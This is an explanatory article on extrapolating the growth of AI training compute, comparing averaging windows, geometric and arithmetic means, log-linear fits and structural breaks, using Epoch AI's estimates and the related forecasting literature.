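# Choosing an averaging window and a type of mean when extrapolating the growth of AI training compute

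## Training compute, growth rates and the averages taken of them

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP is an amount of computation, whereas FLOP/s, which chip makers quote for their hardware, is a speed. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 (2020) and about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its successor GPT-4 (2023).

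Forecasters extrapolate training compute because it is one of the few inputs to AI they can quantify, and because it tends to rise with performance. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, name compute, data and algorithms as the fundamental factors of progress and call compute the easiest to quantify. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to greater scale, and recommends recent compute growth as the baseline for expectations, adjusted for any bottlenecks or speed-ups. Compute forecasts also have a regulatory use, because some AI rules apply above a fixed number of FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) therefore forecasts how many models will exceed 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP in each year to 2028.

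Such forecasts compound a yearly rate, so small differences in the rate become large ones in the result. Over five years, training compute grows 1,024-fold at 4x a year and 3,125-fold at 5x a year.

The published figures usually cover only the final training run. Developers often train a model several times to find good settings, but their papers seldom report these trial runs, so Sevilla and colleagues left them out. A company that moved compute from final runs to experiments would appear to be slowing down in these data, even if its total compute stayed the same.

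### Estimating compute that developers do not disclose

Some developers report training compute directly. For the rest, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation of its model database, describes three methods. The one it prefers is to count the operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and an epoch is one pass through the data. For a language model, the examples are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one example. Running the example forward through the network takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working backward to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

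When a paper describes the architecture in detail, Epoch AI instead adds up the operations in the forward pass layer by layer. For the original Transformer of 2017, the design behind today's language models, the forward pass takes about 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token. Training took 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each. Multiplying the FLOP per token by the total number of tokens, and then by three to include the backward pass, gives about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

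The other main method multiplies chip-time by the chip's peak speed and by the utilisation, the share of that speed actually reached. OpenAI said that it trained iGPT-L, a version of its image model ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 V100-days, the work of a single V100 chip over 2,500 days. At a peak of 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The utilisation is the weak point, because large training runs typically reach 30 to 50%, and at 50% the same run would come out at 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. Earlier estimates rested on rougher guesses. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the paper by Sevilla and colleagues, says that the team often assumed 10% and sometimes had to infer the type of chip from the year of publication.

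When both kinds of information are scarce, researchers can estimate compute from benchmark scores. They fit S-shaped curves of score against compute for models whose compute they know, then use the curves to find the compute that matches the score of a model whose compute is undisclosed. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because the estimates already assume that relationship.

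Epoch AI labels its records "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", with 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 and 31 in either direction, respectively. GPT-4 is labeled "Speculative" because its estimate depends on secondhand reports about its hardware and training time. Errors in the estimates distort the growth rate if they change along the series, but not if every estimate is too high by the same factor.

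That makes the recent decline in disclosure a problem. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 for openness, reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 in one year and lists training compute among the subjects companies are least open about.

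Stanford HAI points out that outsiders can still estimate compute, but the public series lack estimates for some of the newest models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited 62 selected systems and found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. The 19 include every closed release from 2026 in the sample. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had an estimate. Costa selected the systems for a particular analysis, so these proportions do not describe the whole field. Still, the difference between closed and open-weight systems is hard to dismiss as chance, and the gaps are worst among recent releases, where forecasters most want data.

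### Which models go into the trend

The broadest sample in common use consists of notable models. Under the June 2026 criteria in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies if it advanced the state of the art, has more than 5,000 citations or a million monthly users, or has similar historical importance. It also qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. For their milestone models, an earlier version of this category, Sevilla and colleagues set the citation threshold at 1,000 and used judgement for models from 2020 onward, because new papers had not had time to collect citations. None of these samples includes every model. A cost criterion may also tilt the latest years toward large models, because an expensive model qualifies on the day of its release, while a cheap but influential one may not qualify until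 later.

Frontier models are a narrower group. Epoch AI currently counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released, and keeps it in the sample after larger models overtake it. This rule replaced one that selected models at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average log compute of their period. Epoch AI found the new rule less sensitive to outliers. The fitted growth rate barely changed when Epoch AI varied the cutoff between the top 5 and the top 20, but switching from the old rule to the new one changed the measured trend noticeably. Some series use a top five, including the one for language models in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard of growth rates.

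A running top ten includes only models with compute estimates. If a large closed model has no estimate, a smaller model takes its place, and the frontier looks lower than it is.

The narrowest sample keeps only models that used more compute than any before them. Sevilla and colleagues advise against fitting trends to it, because a few projects that used unusually large amounts of compute can dominate the result. The standard example is AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that DeepMind released in 2017. According to a comparison they cite, GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute. Anyone who measured growth between these two models would find almost none in three years, mainly because DeepMind had used so much compute on AlphaGo Zero.

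### Four ways to state one growth rate

Suppose training compute quadruples every year. Its annual growth factor is then 4, usually written 4x a year. The log growth rate is the natural logarithm of that factor, ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the log growth rate, 0.69 / 1.39, or about half a year. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so compute grows by log₁₀ 4 ≈ 0.6 OOMs a year.

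| Growth factor per year | Log growth rate | Doubling time | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.69 | 12 months | 0.30 |
| 4x | 1.39 | 6 months | 0.60 |
| 5x | 1.61 | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| 10x | 2.30 | 3.6 months | 1.00 |

All four describe the same thing, but a disagreement can look larger in one than in another. Doubling times of five and six months sound close, but over five years they give twelve and ten doublings, which are 4,096-fold and 1,024-fold increases.

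Log growth rates are the easiest to calculate with because they add. Growth of 4x followed by growth of 5x is growth of 20x, and in logarithms, ln 4 + ln 5 is 1.39 + 1.61 = 3.00, which is ln 20. Growth over several years can therefore be averaged by taking the ordinary mean of the yearly log growth rates.

### Two means

If compute grows by factors of 10, 1, 10 and 1 over four successive years, it increases 100-fold in total.

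The arithmetic mean is the sum of the yearly factors divided by their number, here (10 + 1 + 10 + 1) / 4 = 5.5. The geometric mean is the constant yearly factor that would have produced the same total growth, here the fourth root of 100, or about 3.16. Averaging the log growth rates and converting the result back into a factor gives the same value as the geometric mean.

Only the geometric mean reproduces the actual total growth. Four years at the geometric mean of 3.16x per year give 100-fold growth, while four years at the arithmetic mean of 5.5x give 915-fold growth. The two means are equal if the growth factor is the same every year. Otherwise the arithmetic mean is higher, and more variable growth generally widens the gap.

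The arithmetic mean also depends on the length of the step. Over the same four years, compute grows by a factor of 10 in each two-year period, so the arithmetic mean is 10x per two years, or 3.16x a year, compared with 5.5x when the steps are one year long. The geometric mean is 3.16x a year in both cases. This dependence is especially awkward for training compute because models come out at irregular intervals, and analysts have to choose how to convert them into yearly values.

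Economists have long known that the arithmetic and geometric means of growth rates differ. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Uneven development on a global scale* warns that averaging annual growth rates can mislead, and summarises past growth with the compound annual rate, which is the geometric mean. Whether a forecaster should compound the same mean into the future is a separate and contested question.

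### Endpoints and fitted lines

The geometric mean has a property that is easy to overlook. Write C₀ for compute at the start of the window and Cₙ for compute n years later. Multiplying the yearly factors together gives

(C₁/C₀) × (C₂/C₁) × … × (Cₙ/Cₙ₋₁) = Cₙ/C₀

because every value in between cancels. The geometric mean is therefore (Cₙ/C₀)^(1/n), and it depends only on the first and last values. Our World in Data gives the same calculation in logarithmic form for population growth, ln(pₙ/p₀)/n, where p is population.

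The geometric mean of growth in training compute depends only on the first and last estimates in the window, and both are uncertain. If true growth was 4x a year but the estimate for the last model is three times the true value, the geometric mean is 5.3x over a four-year window and 4.5x over a ten-year window. An equally large error in the middle of the window would have no effect.

A log-linear fit is the usual alternative. It plots the logarithm of compute against time and uses the straight line that minimises the sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The slope of this line is a log growth rate. *Calculation methods*, from the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, converts such a slope b into a yearly percentage with exp(b) − 1 and notes that the method takes all observations into account. The World Bank lists both least-squares and endpoint rates among its standard methods.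 For training compute, the fit has the further advantage of not needing yearly values, since each model can be plotted at its own release date.

Sevilla and colleagues used log-linear fits throughout. To get confidence intervals, they refitted the line to 1,000 random resamples of their data, each time multiplying every compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 to allow for error in the estimates. That range is narrow compared with the factor of 31 that Epoch AI now allows for its most speculative records.

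The fit uses every point but gives the middle years more weight. With five values spaced a year apart, the slope is a weighted average of the four annual log growth rates, with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, while the geometric mean gives each year 0.25. If the annual growth factors are 10, 1, 10 and 1, both methods give 3.16x. If both tenfold jumps fall in the middle years, the fit gives 3.98x, and if they fall in the first and last years, it gives 2.51x. Total growth is 100-fold in all three cases, so the geometric mean stays at 3.16x.

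### Stationary growth and two kinds of noise

An average of past growth is useful for forecasting only if future growth resembles past growth in some respect. The simplest assumption is that growth is stationary, meaning that its average and variability do not change over time. Under this assumption, compute itself can still rise a millionfold, and growth can still differ greatly from year to year. Yearly growth factors of 10, 1, 10 and 1 could come from a stationary process with large swings, while 10, 10, 1 and 1 look more like a break, a date at which the underlying rate changed abruptly. Both sequences have the same geometric mean, and four observations are far too few to tell a stationary process from a break.

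Even when growth is stationary, the effect of an unusual year on later compute depends on the model. In a random walk with drift, each year's log growth is a constant plus a shock, and the shock permanently shifts the level of the series. In a model with noise around a trend, compute follows a fixed growth path, and deviations from it are temporary.

Suppose compute starts at 1 and its underlying growth is 4x a year, but in the first year compute turns out twice as high as expected, with no surprises afterwards.

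| Year | No shock | Random walk with drift | Noise around a trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 128 | 64 |

At the end of the first year the two series are identical. A forecaster who assumes a random walk multiplies the latest value by 4 and expects 32. One who assumes noise around a trend expects a return to the trend, at 16, so growth in the second year is only 2x. A lasting increase in training budgets would behave like the random walk, while AlphaGo Zero looks more like temporary noise.

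The best way to measure growth also depends on whether compute follows a random walk or scatters around a fixed trend. For a random walk with independent and equally variable yearly shocks, the geometric mean is the natural estimate of the drift, because the values between the endpoints add no information about it. If compute instead deviates independently from a fixed trend, the log-linear fit does better because it uses all the points rather than just two noisy ones. When the growth rate is known, the typical error of a random-walk forecast, measured in logarithms, grows with the square root of the forecast horizon, so it is twice as large four years ahead as one year ahead. Around a fixed trend, the typical error stays the same at every horizon.

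In practice, disputes about extrapolating training compute are about the averaging window and the type of mean. Published growth rates differ according to the years they cover, and forecasters disagree about which mean to compound. In the four-year example, compounding the geometric mean of all four years over five years gives 316-fold growth. Over the same five years, the geometric mean of the last three years gives 46-fold growth, and the arithmetic mean of all four gives about 5,000-fold.

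## The case for a long averaging window

The main argument for a long averaging window is that it gives a more precise estimate of the underlying growth rate. Training compute grows unevenly, so an average over two or three years can reflect an unusually fast or slow period. Over a decade or more, fast and slow years partly cancel out.

The leading example is Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that training compute was growing 4x to 5x a year. Epoch AI recommended this range as the baseline for forecasts and thought the rate likely to hold in the near future, absent new bottlenecks or large breakthroughs. The range is a judgement based on several log-linear fits, so it has no confidence level. Epoch AI fitted notable models, frontier models, language models and the largest models of three companies separately. It also checked that growth of 4x to 5x a year from GPT-3 would roughly match the compute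 of the largest models of 2023. Recent data influenced the range too. Frontier models grew 5.3x a year over the full period, but Epoch AI found that their growth slowed around 2018.

In the November 2026 version of its dashboard, Epoch AI gives a similar current figure of 5x a year since 2020 for frontier language models, and a total increase of about 10,000-fold among the top five. Its summary of key findings gives a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. The summary also lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although some newer models have no public estimate.

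Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also build on steady compute growth in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, which models the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. They take it as an empirical fact that compute grew at a constant rate over 2019–2025, but say it is unclear whether that pace will last through 2030.

In practice, a long window means the longest period over which the growth rate appears to have been the same. Sevilla and colleagues have data going back to 1952, but they found that training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months before deep learning (1.3x to 1.6x a year) and every 4 to 9 months afterwards (2.5x to 8x a year). Nobody proposes averaging across that change. Sevilla and colleagues saw no clear jump that would date the start of the deep learning era, but their results barely changed whether they started it in 2010 or 2012.

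### How precision depends on the number of years

Suppose compute follows a random walk with drift. Write g for the underlying log growth rate and e₁, e₂, …, eₙ for the shocks of n successive years, independent of one another and each with standard deviation s. The average of the observed log growth rates is then

g + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

The variances of independent shocks add, so the sum has variance ns². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves s²/n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is the square root of that:

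standard error = s / √n

Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, applies this formula to 2,669 daily changes in the dollar–euro exchange rate. The average change was smaller than its standard error, so even ten years of data could not establish any drift. Drift in training compute is easier to detect because it is so large, but halving the standard error still takes four times as many years of data.

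If s = 0.8, for example, a shock of one standard deviation multiplies or divides a year's growth factor by about 2.2. The standard error is 0.57 for a two-year window and 0.21 for a fourteen-year window.

To see what this does to a forecast, one needs a formula from Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, a study of how technologies become cheaper. If the window covers m years and the forecast looks τ years ahead, the mean squared error of the forecast, in logarithms, is

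s² × (τ + τ²/m)

when s is known. The term τ comes from future shocks, which no amount of past data can remove. The term τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated rate, which the forecaster repeats every year. The two are equal when the horizon is as long as the window, and beyond that the error in the rate dominates.

| Window | Standard error | Measured 4x a year, ± one standard error | Measured 4x a year, 90% range | Typical error of a five-year forecast |
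|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.57 | 2.3x to 7.0x | 1.6x to 10.1x | factor of 28 |
| 5 years | 0.36 | 2.8x to 5.7x | 2.2x to 7.2x | factor of 13 |
| 14 years | 0.21 | 3.2x to 5.0x | 2.8x to 5.7x | factor of 8 |

Lengthening the window from two years to fourteen greatly reduces the error. Lengthening it further would help much less, because even an unlimited window would leave a typical five-year error of a factor of 6.

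These ranges understate the uncertainty, especially for the short window, because they assume that the forecaster knows s. With two years of data, the forecaster has to estimate s from only two observations. If that estimate were 0.8, a 90% range that accounts for the uncertainty in s would run from 0.1x to 142x a year, while the fourteen-year range would widen only slightly, to between 2.7x and 5.8x.

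A yearly standard deviation of 0.8 is not an odd choice, judging by the costs of other technologies. Farmer and Lafond report yearly standard deviations of 0.24 for transistors, 0.38 for DRAM memory chips and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. They also find that faster-improving technologies tend to be more volatile, and extending their two fitted curves to a rate of 4x a year gives 0.64 and 1.07. This evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion, because 4x a year is well beyond the fastest technology in their sample and the curves describe unit costs, not training compute.

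Under a random walk, collecting more models from the same two years only helps measure the two ends better. Models from the same year share that year's shock, so only more years add new shocks to average over.

With noise around a trend, extra models do help. The standard error of a log-linear slope is then

σ / √( Σ (tᵢ − t̄)² )

where σ is the standard deviation of the deviations from the line, tᵢ is the date of each observation and t̄ is the average date. For one value a year over n years, counting both ends, the sum is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/12. With σ = 0.8 the standard error is again 0.57 for two years, but only 0.05 for fourteen, which turns a measured 4x into a 90% range of 3.7x to 4.3x. The longer window cuts the error twelvefold here, compared with 2.6-fold for a random walk. It contains more points, and a given error at either end tilts a long line less than a short one.

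A long window also reduces the effect of errors in the estimates at its ends, and such errors can be very large. The comparison that Sevilla and colleagues cited implies about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. A later list from Epoch AI gives 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 300 times lower. An error of that size in the last value would multiply a two-year geometric mean by 17 and a fourteen-year one by 1.5.

### Epoch AI's estimates and their dependence on the sample

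A longer window gives a more precise estimate of growth in the training compute of notable models. Epoch AI found growth of 4.1x a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. Using only data from February 2022 onward, it found 4.4x, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. Compounded over five years, the long window's interval gives total growth of about 690-fold to 2,060-fold, compared with about 8-fold to 230,000-fold for the short window.

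The similar central values, which Epoch AI took as a sign that the trend had held, are weak evidence of that, because an interval from 1.5x to 11.8x is also consistent with a near-halt or a dramatic acceleration. The comparison does show that two years of notable models are not enough to tell whether the trend held, because their training compute varies too widely. In Epoch AI's list, models from 2017 alone range from 2.3 × 10¹⁵ to 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

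The long-window estimate has also been fairly stable as the database has grown. The 2022 analysis of 98 models found growth of 4.4x a year, and the 2024 analysis of 333 found 4.1x. A later fit to 428 models, the newest from September 2025, gave 4.7x (4.3x to 5.2x), although the headline above that fit gives 4.4x. After five years, growth at 4.7x a year leads to about twice as much compute as growth at 4.1x.

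Changing the type of model moves the estimate much more.

| Sample in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis | Period, to May 2024 | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | from 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Notable models | from February 2022 | 4.4x | 1.5x to 11.8x |
| Frontier models (top ten) | from 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Large-scale models (earlier definition) | from 2010 | 3.7x | 3.4x to 4.0x |
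| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Google DeepMind's top models | from July 2012 | 4.9x | 3.8x to 6.1x |
| OpenAI's top models | from August 2017 | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x |

The two definitions of the largest models use the same years and database, but their confidence intervals do not overlap. Over five years, growth of 5.3x a year compounds to 4,180x, while 3.7x a year compounds to 690x. A confidence interval accounts for chance in which models are selected under one definition, but not for the choice of definition. Varying the cutoff within the current definition changed the estimated growth rate only between 5.15x and 5.44x a year.

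Epoch AI thinks the training compute of language models grew so fast because it began far below the rest of the field and caught up. Such growth cannot continue once these models are the frontier, however many years the average covers. Very small samples are an even worse basis for extrapolation. OpenAI's five flagship GPT models alone gave a growth rate of 10.9x a year, with an interval from 4.0x to 62.6x.

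The narrow intervals also depend on an assumption about the noise. Epoch AI calculated them by resampling individual models, which treats each model's deviation from the line as independent. If the whole field instead follows a random walk, models from the same year are high or low together and the intervals are too narrow. With s = 0.8, the 90% range around 4.1x would be 2.9x to 5.8x. The range would be wider still if fast years tend to follow fast years, as Farmer and Lafond found for technology costs. With their preferred degree of correlation, it would be 2.5x to 6.6x.

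### One exponential or several

A single average makes most sense if a single exponential describes the whole period. Epoch AI compared a straight log-linear fit for notable models with three alternatives. The first let the growth rate change at a break, the second also let the level of compute jump there, and the third was hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises continuously. For the two fits with a break, Epoch AI chose the date that fitted best and required at least ten AI models on each side.

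A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so the comparison has to penalise flexibility. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this with a formula:

BIC = k × ln N − 2 × ln L

k is the number of estimated parameters in the model, N is the number of observations, and L is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under the fitted model. A lower score is better. With 333 observations, each additional parameter adds about 5.8 points, so it improves the score only if the closer fit lowers it by more than that.

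Epoch AI also used tenfold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts, fits the curve to nine of them and measures the error on the tenth, holding out each part in turn. Finally, it repeated the comparison on 1,000 bootstrap samples, drawn at random from the original data, and counted how often each alternative beat the simple exponential on BIC.

| Model of growth | BIC | Cross-validation error | Share of samples in which it beat the simple exponential |
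|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential | 1,351.9 | 3.27 | – |
| Change of rate | 1,358.1 | 3.27 | 42% |
| Change of rate and level | 1,361.3 | 3.28 | 46% |
| Hyperbolic | 1,354.5 | 3.24 | 24% |

The simple exponential had the lowest BIC. Hyperbolic growth had a marginally smaller cross-validation error, but no alternative won in even half the samples. Epoch AI concluded that no alternative was robustly better than a single exponential.

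That falls well short of proving constant growth. A break that wins in 42% or 46% of samples is still plausible, and a chi-squared test of whether the closer fit could be due to chance gave values of about 0.01 for both models with a break. Read as p-values, those are evidence against the simple exponential. But such tests find breaks too easily when the analyst has picked the date to suit the data, so they deserve less weight than the BIC. Cross-validation is also limited because it usually mixes old and new AI models in every part of the data, which makes it a better measure of how well a curve fills gaps in the past than of how well it predicts the future.

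The uncertainty in the estimates for the break is a stronger reason to keep the single exponential. The best estimate of the break's date was December 2018, with a 90% interval from November 2013 to October 2023. The estimated growth rate after the break was 5.6x a year, with an interval from 3.9x to over 100,000x, so a forecaster who believed in the break would have learned almost nothing about the rate to use now. Epoch AI said that it could not rule out an acceleration.

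### When the rate has changed

The main objection to long windows is that a precise estimate of past average growth is of little use if the growth rate has since changed. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example with 500 observations in which the mean changes after the first 250. The average of all 500 misses the current mean by half the difference between the old and new means. Adding observations from both periods makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce this bias. The paper's method drops the long window when its estimate differs from the shorter window's by more than a threshold.

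Suppose training compute grew 6x a year for seven years and then 3x a year for seven more. The geometric mean over all fourteen years is 4.2x a year. If growth continued at 3x, a five-year forecast using that mean would be almost six times too high.

The long window can still give the better forecast after a smaller change in growth. Under a random walk with s = 0.8, the standard error is 0.30 for the last seven years and 0.21 for all fourteen. If growth changed seven years ago, the long window's bias outweighs its smaller standard error only when the growth factor changed by more than about 1.5 times, for instance from 4x to below 2.6x. If the change happened just two years ago, the threshold rises to about 1.8 times, because two years of data give a poor estimate of the new rate. With noise around a trend, the short window is more precise than under a random walk, and a change of about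 1.3 times seven years ago is enough to justify using it.

These thresholds assume that the forecaster knows when the break occurred, but its date and size both have to be estimated from the same few years of data. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) says that in economic series the date of a recent break may be easy to identify, but its size is hard to estimate precisely. It adds that no fully satisfactory procedure for choosing the window seems to exist. Short windows can also leave out rare but important events, as they did in the financial crisis, when they did not reflect earlier turbulence.

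Evidence from other technologies favours long windows. Farmer and Lafond took 53 technologies and, for successive past dates, forecast later costs using only data from the preceding years. The errors fell as the window lengthened from 4 years to 16, the longest in the main comparison, roughly as one would expect if the underlying rates were constant. The series contained several clear breaks, but these were not large or common enough to spoil the forecasts. However, Farmer and Lafond had dropped 13 technologies without statistically significant improvement, which may have removed some whose progress stalled. It is also unclear whether training compute is as steady as the costs they studied.

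Defenders of the long window can also reply that many apparent breaks are noise. In a random walk, a few years of fast growth followed by a few years of slow growth can look like a change of trend. *Spurious Break* (Nunes, Kuan and Newbold, 1995) showed that an analyst who looks for a break in such a series can find one near the middle even when there is none. *Spurious number of breaks* (Nunes, Newbold and Kuan, 1996) showed that the BIC, the criterion Epoch AI used, finds too many breaks in series of this kind. The middle of Epoch AI's 2010–2024 window is early 2017, not far from the apparent slowdown at the frontier, though a genuine slowdown could fall there too.

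Anyone who explains away the slowdown in frontier models as the wandering of a random walk also has to give up the narrow 4.9x to 5.7x interval. If training compute follows a random walk, apparent breaks in its trend are suspect, but its average growth is also much more uncertain than the published intervals suggest. Those intervals are about right if models scatter independently around a fixed trend, but then a break that clearly improves the fit is harder to dismiss. This conflict does not arise for notable models, since Epoch AI treated them as independent and still found no robust break.

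## The case for a recent window or a break in the trend

The objection that growth has changed is stronger for frontier models. Epoch AI found no robust break in the trend for notable models, but for frontier models, a trend with a break had a better BIC than a simple exponential in every bootstrap sample.

Growth rates from before mid-2020 would have given poor forecasts for the next five years, either too high or too low depending on the sample. Using only models from 2010 to June 2020, Epoch AI found that frontier training compute grew 6.9x a year (90% confidence interval 5.9x to 8.0x). Compounding that rate from GPT-3 gives about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2025, twelve times the estimate for Grok 4, which came out that month. Training compute for notable models grew only 3.2x a year over the same decade, and a forecast at that rate would have been about four times too low.

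### A slower frontier since about 2018

Epoch AI compared the same growth models it had used for notable AI models, both with and without DeepMind's Go-playing systems AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master in the data.

| Frontier sample and model of growth | BIC compared with the simple exponential | Cross-validation error | Growth per year (after the break, if any) | 90% interval | Break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
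| All models, simple exponential | – | 0.74 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x | – |
| All models, change of rate | −37.9 | 0.63 | 3.3x | 2.8x to 4.1x | January 2018 |
| All models, change of rate and level | −44.2 | 0.60 | 4.4x | 3.7x to 5.3x | June 2018 |
| Without AlphaGo, simple exponential | – | 0.53 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x | – |
| Without AlphaGo, change of rate | −20.9 | 0.51 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x | January 2018 |
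| Without AlphaGo, change of rate and level | −19.2 | 0.54 | 4.8x | 3.8x to 6.0x | August 2018 |

Epoch AI prefers to summarize the trend as a change in growth rate, excluding the AlphaGo systems, which gives growth of 4.2x a year after about 2018. Including those systems lowers the figure to 3.3x. Over five years, compute would grow about 4,200-fold at 5.3x a year, 1,300-fold at 4.2x and 400-fold at 3.3x.

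Epoch AI left the two systems out because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data, which is unusual in machine learning. They also used so much compute for their time that they make growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. If the much lower figure for AlphaGo Zero in Epoch AI's later list is correct, the system was an ordinary large model for 2017, and the earlier, higher figure should not have influenced the trend.

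The slowdown is better established than its size. The estimated recent rate ranges from 3.3x to 4.8x, depending on whether the fit includes the AlphaGo systems and whether it allows a jump in level. The interval around 4.8x includes 5.3x, the rate from the simple exponential. Cross-validation supports the break less strongly than BIC does. Without the AlphaGo systems, letting the rate change reduced the error only from 0.53 to 0.51, and letting the level change as well raised it to 0.54.

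The date of the break is also uncertain, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019 for the preferred fit. Epoch AI calls this an 80% interval in one place and a 90% interval in another. Hyperbolic growth did worse than the simple exponential in every sample, so the frontier data up to 2024 do not support a steady acceleration.

*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), an earlier brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also found a slowdown. It kept only models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. A line with a kink fitted these models far better than a straight one. The difference in the Bayesian information criterion was 32, and Lohn counts anything between 5 and 10 as strong evidence. The Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters differently, gave odds of fifty million to one in favor of the kink.

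Those odds are weaker evidence than they seem, because they treat models as independent and compare only two shapes of trend. Lohn also used Epoch AI's data, so the two results are not independent evidence. Epoch AI considers Lohn's selection rule more sensitive to outliers than its own, since one exceptional record raises the threshold for every later model.

Lohn's other example is the GPT series. About 250 days passed between the first and second GPT models, 500 between the second and third, and 1,000 between the third and fourth. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each model was roughly 100 times larger than the one before. These round numbers imply that growth fell from about 830x a year to 29x and then to 5.4x. The geometric mean over the whole series is 18x a year, more than three times the latest rate. A forecaster who uses that mean is partly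 projecting the first two rates forward, though nobody would project either one by itself.

Looking only at the largest training run exaggerates changes in the growth rate. The largest run's compute doubled less than once from 2018 to 2021, after doubling about ten times in the preceding three years, according to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*.

### Language models after they caught up

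Among the ten largest language models, a simple exponential fit gave growth of 10x a year from June 2017 to May 2024. Adding a break around June 2020, close to the launch of GPT-3, improved the fit in 98% of bootstrap samples. After the break, growth was 5.0x a year (interval 3.1x to 7.3x).

The case for dropping old data is stronger for language models than for the frontier as a whole. The cross-validation error fell from 0.51 to 0.42, a much larger improvement than for frontier models without the AlphaGo systems. The change also has a plausible explanation, which is that language models had finished catching up with the rest of the field. Compounding 10x a year from GPT-3 gives 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP by July 2025, about 80 times the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI's dashboard measures its current trend from 2020, which leaves out most of the catch-up period.

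The growth rate after the break is uncertain. Allowing the level of compute to jump at the break, as well as the growth rate to change, raises the estimate from 5.0x to 6.7x per year, and Epoch AI said the evidence was consistent with rates up to 7x. After five years, growth at 6.7x per year gives more than four times as much compute as growth at 5.0x.

In other samples, searching for breaks can lead a forecaster to extrapolate noise. For all notable language models, a fit that allowed both the growth rate and the level to change put the break in November 2022 and estimated growth after it at 71x a year, with an interval of 3.9x to 9,773x. The simple exponential had a better BIC.

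For Google DeepMind's top models, BIC strongly favoured a break in January 2018, but cross-validation error rose from 1.37 for the simple exponential to 1.42 when the growth rate changed at the break, and to 1.50 when the level changed as well. The recent rate was 3.5x with a change of rate alone and 5.2x with both changes, compared with 4.9x for the simple exponential. Because the two fits disagreed about whether growth had slowed or sped up, Epoch AI kept the simple trend. A break is more credible when it improves predictions as well as BIC, remains after small changes to the fit and has an explanation that does not come from the same data.

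### The slowdown in chip sales

Sales of AI chips are a second example of a recent change. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 6x in 2023 but only 2.5x a year since 2024. The 2023 surge, led by Nvidia's H100 chip, followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. An average over both periods would overstate the recent growth rate.

Growth of 6x in 2023 followed by three years at 2.5x has a geometric mean of 3.1x a year. Over five years, growing at 3.1x leads to about three times as much computing power as growing at 2.5x, and that difference comes entirely from including 2023 in the window.

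Growth in total computing capacity also seems to have slowed. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put it at 3.3x a year since 2022, whereas Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page of recent findings, gives 2.6x for the past year. The total responds slowly to changes in sales because it still includes chips from earlier years. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5x a year, growth in the total will approach 2.5x.

The chip data cover too short a period to be much evidence for or against a further slowdown. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between Nvidia's chip generations.

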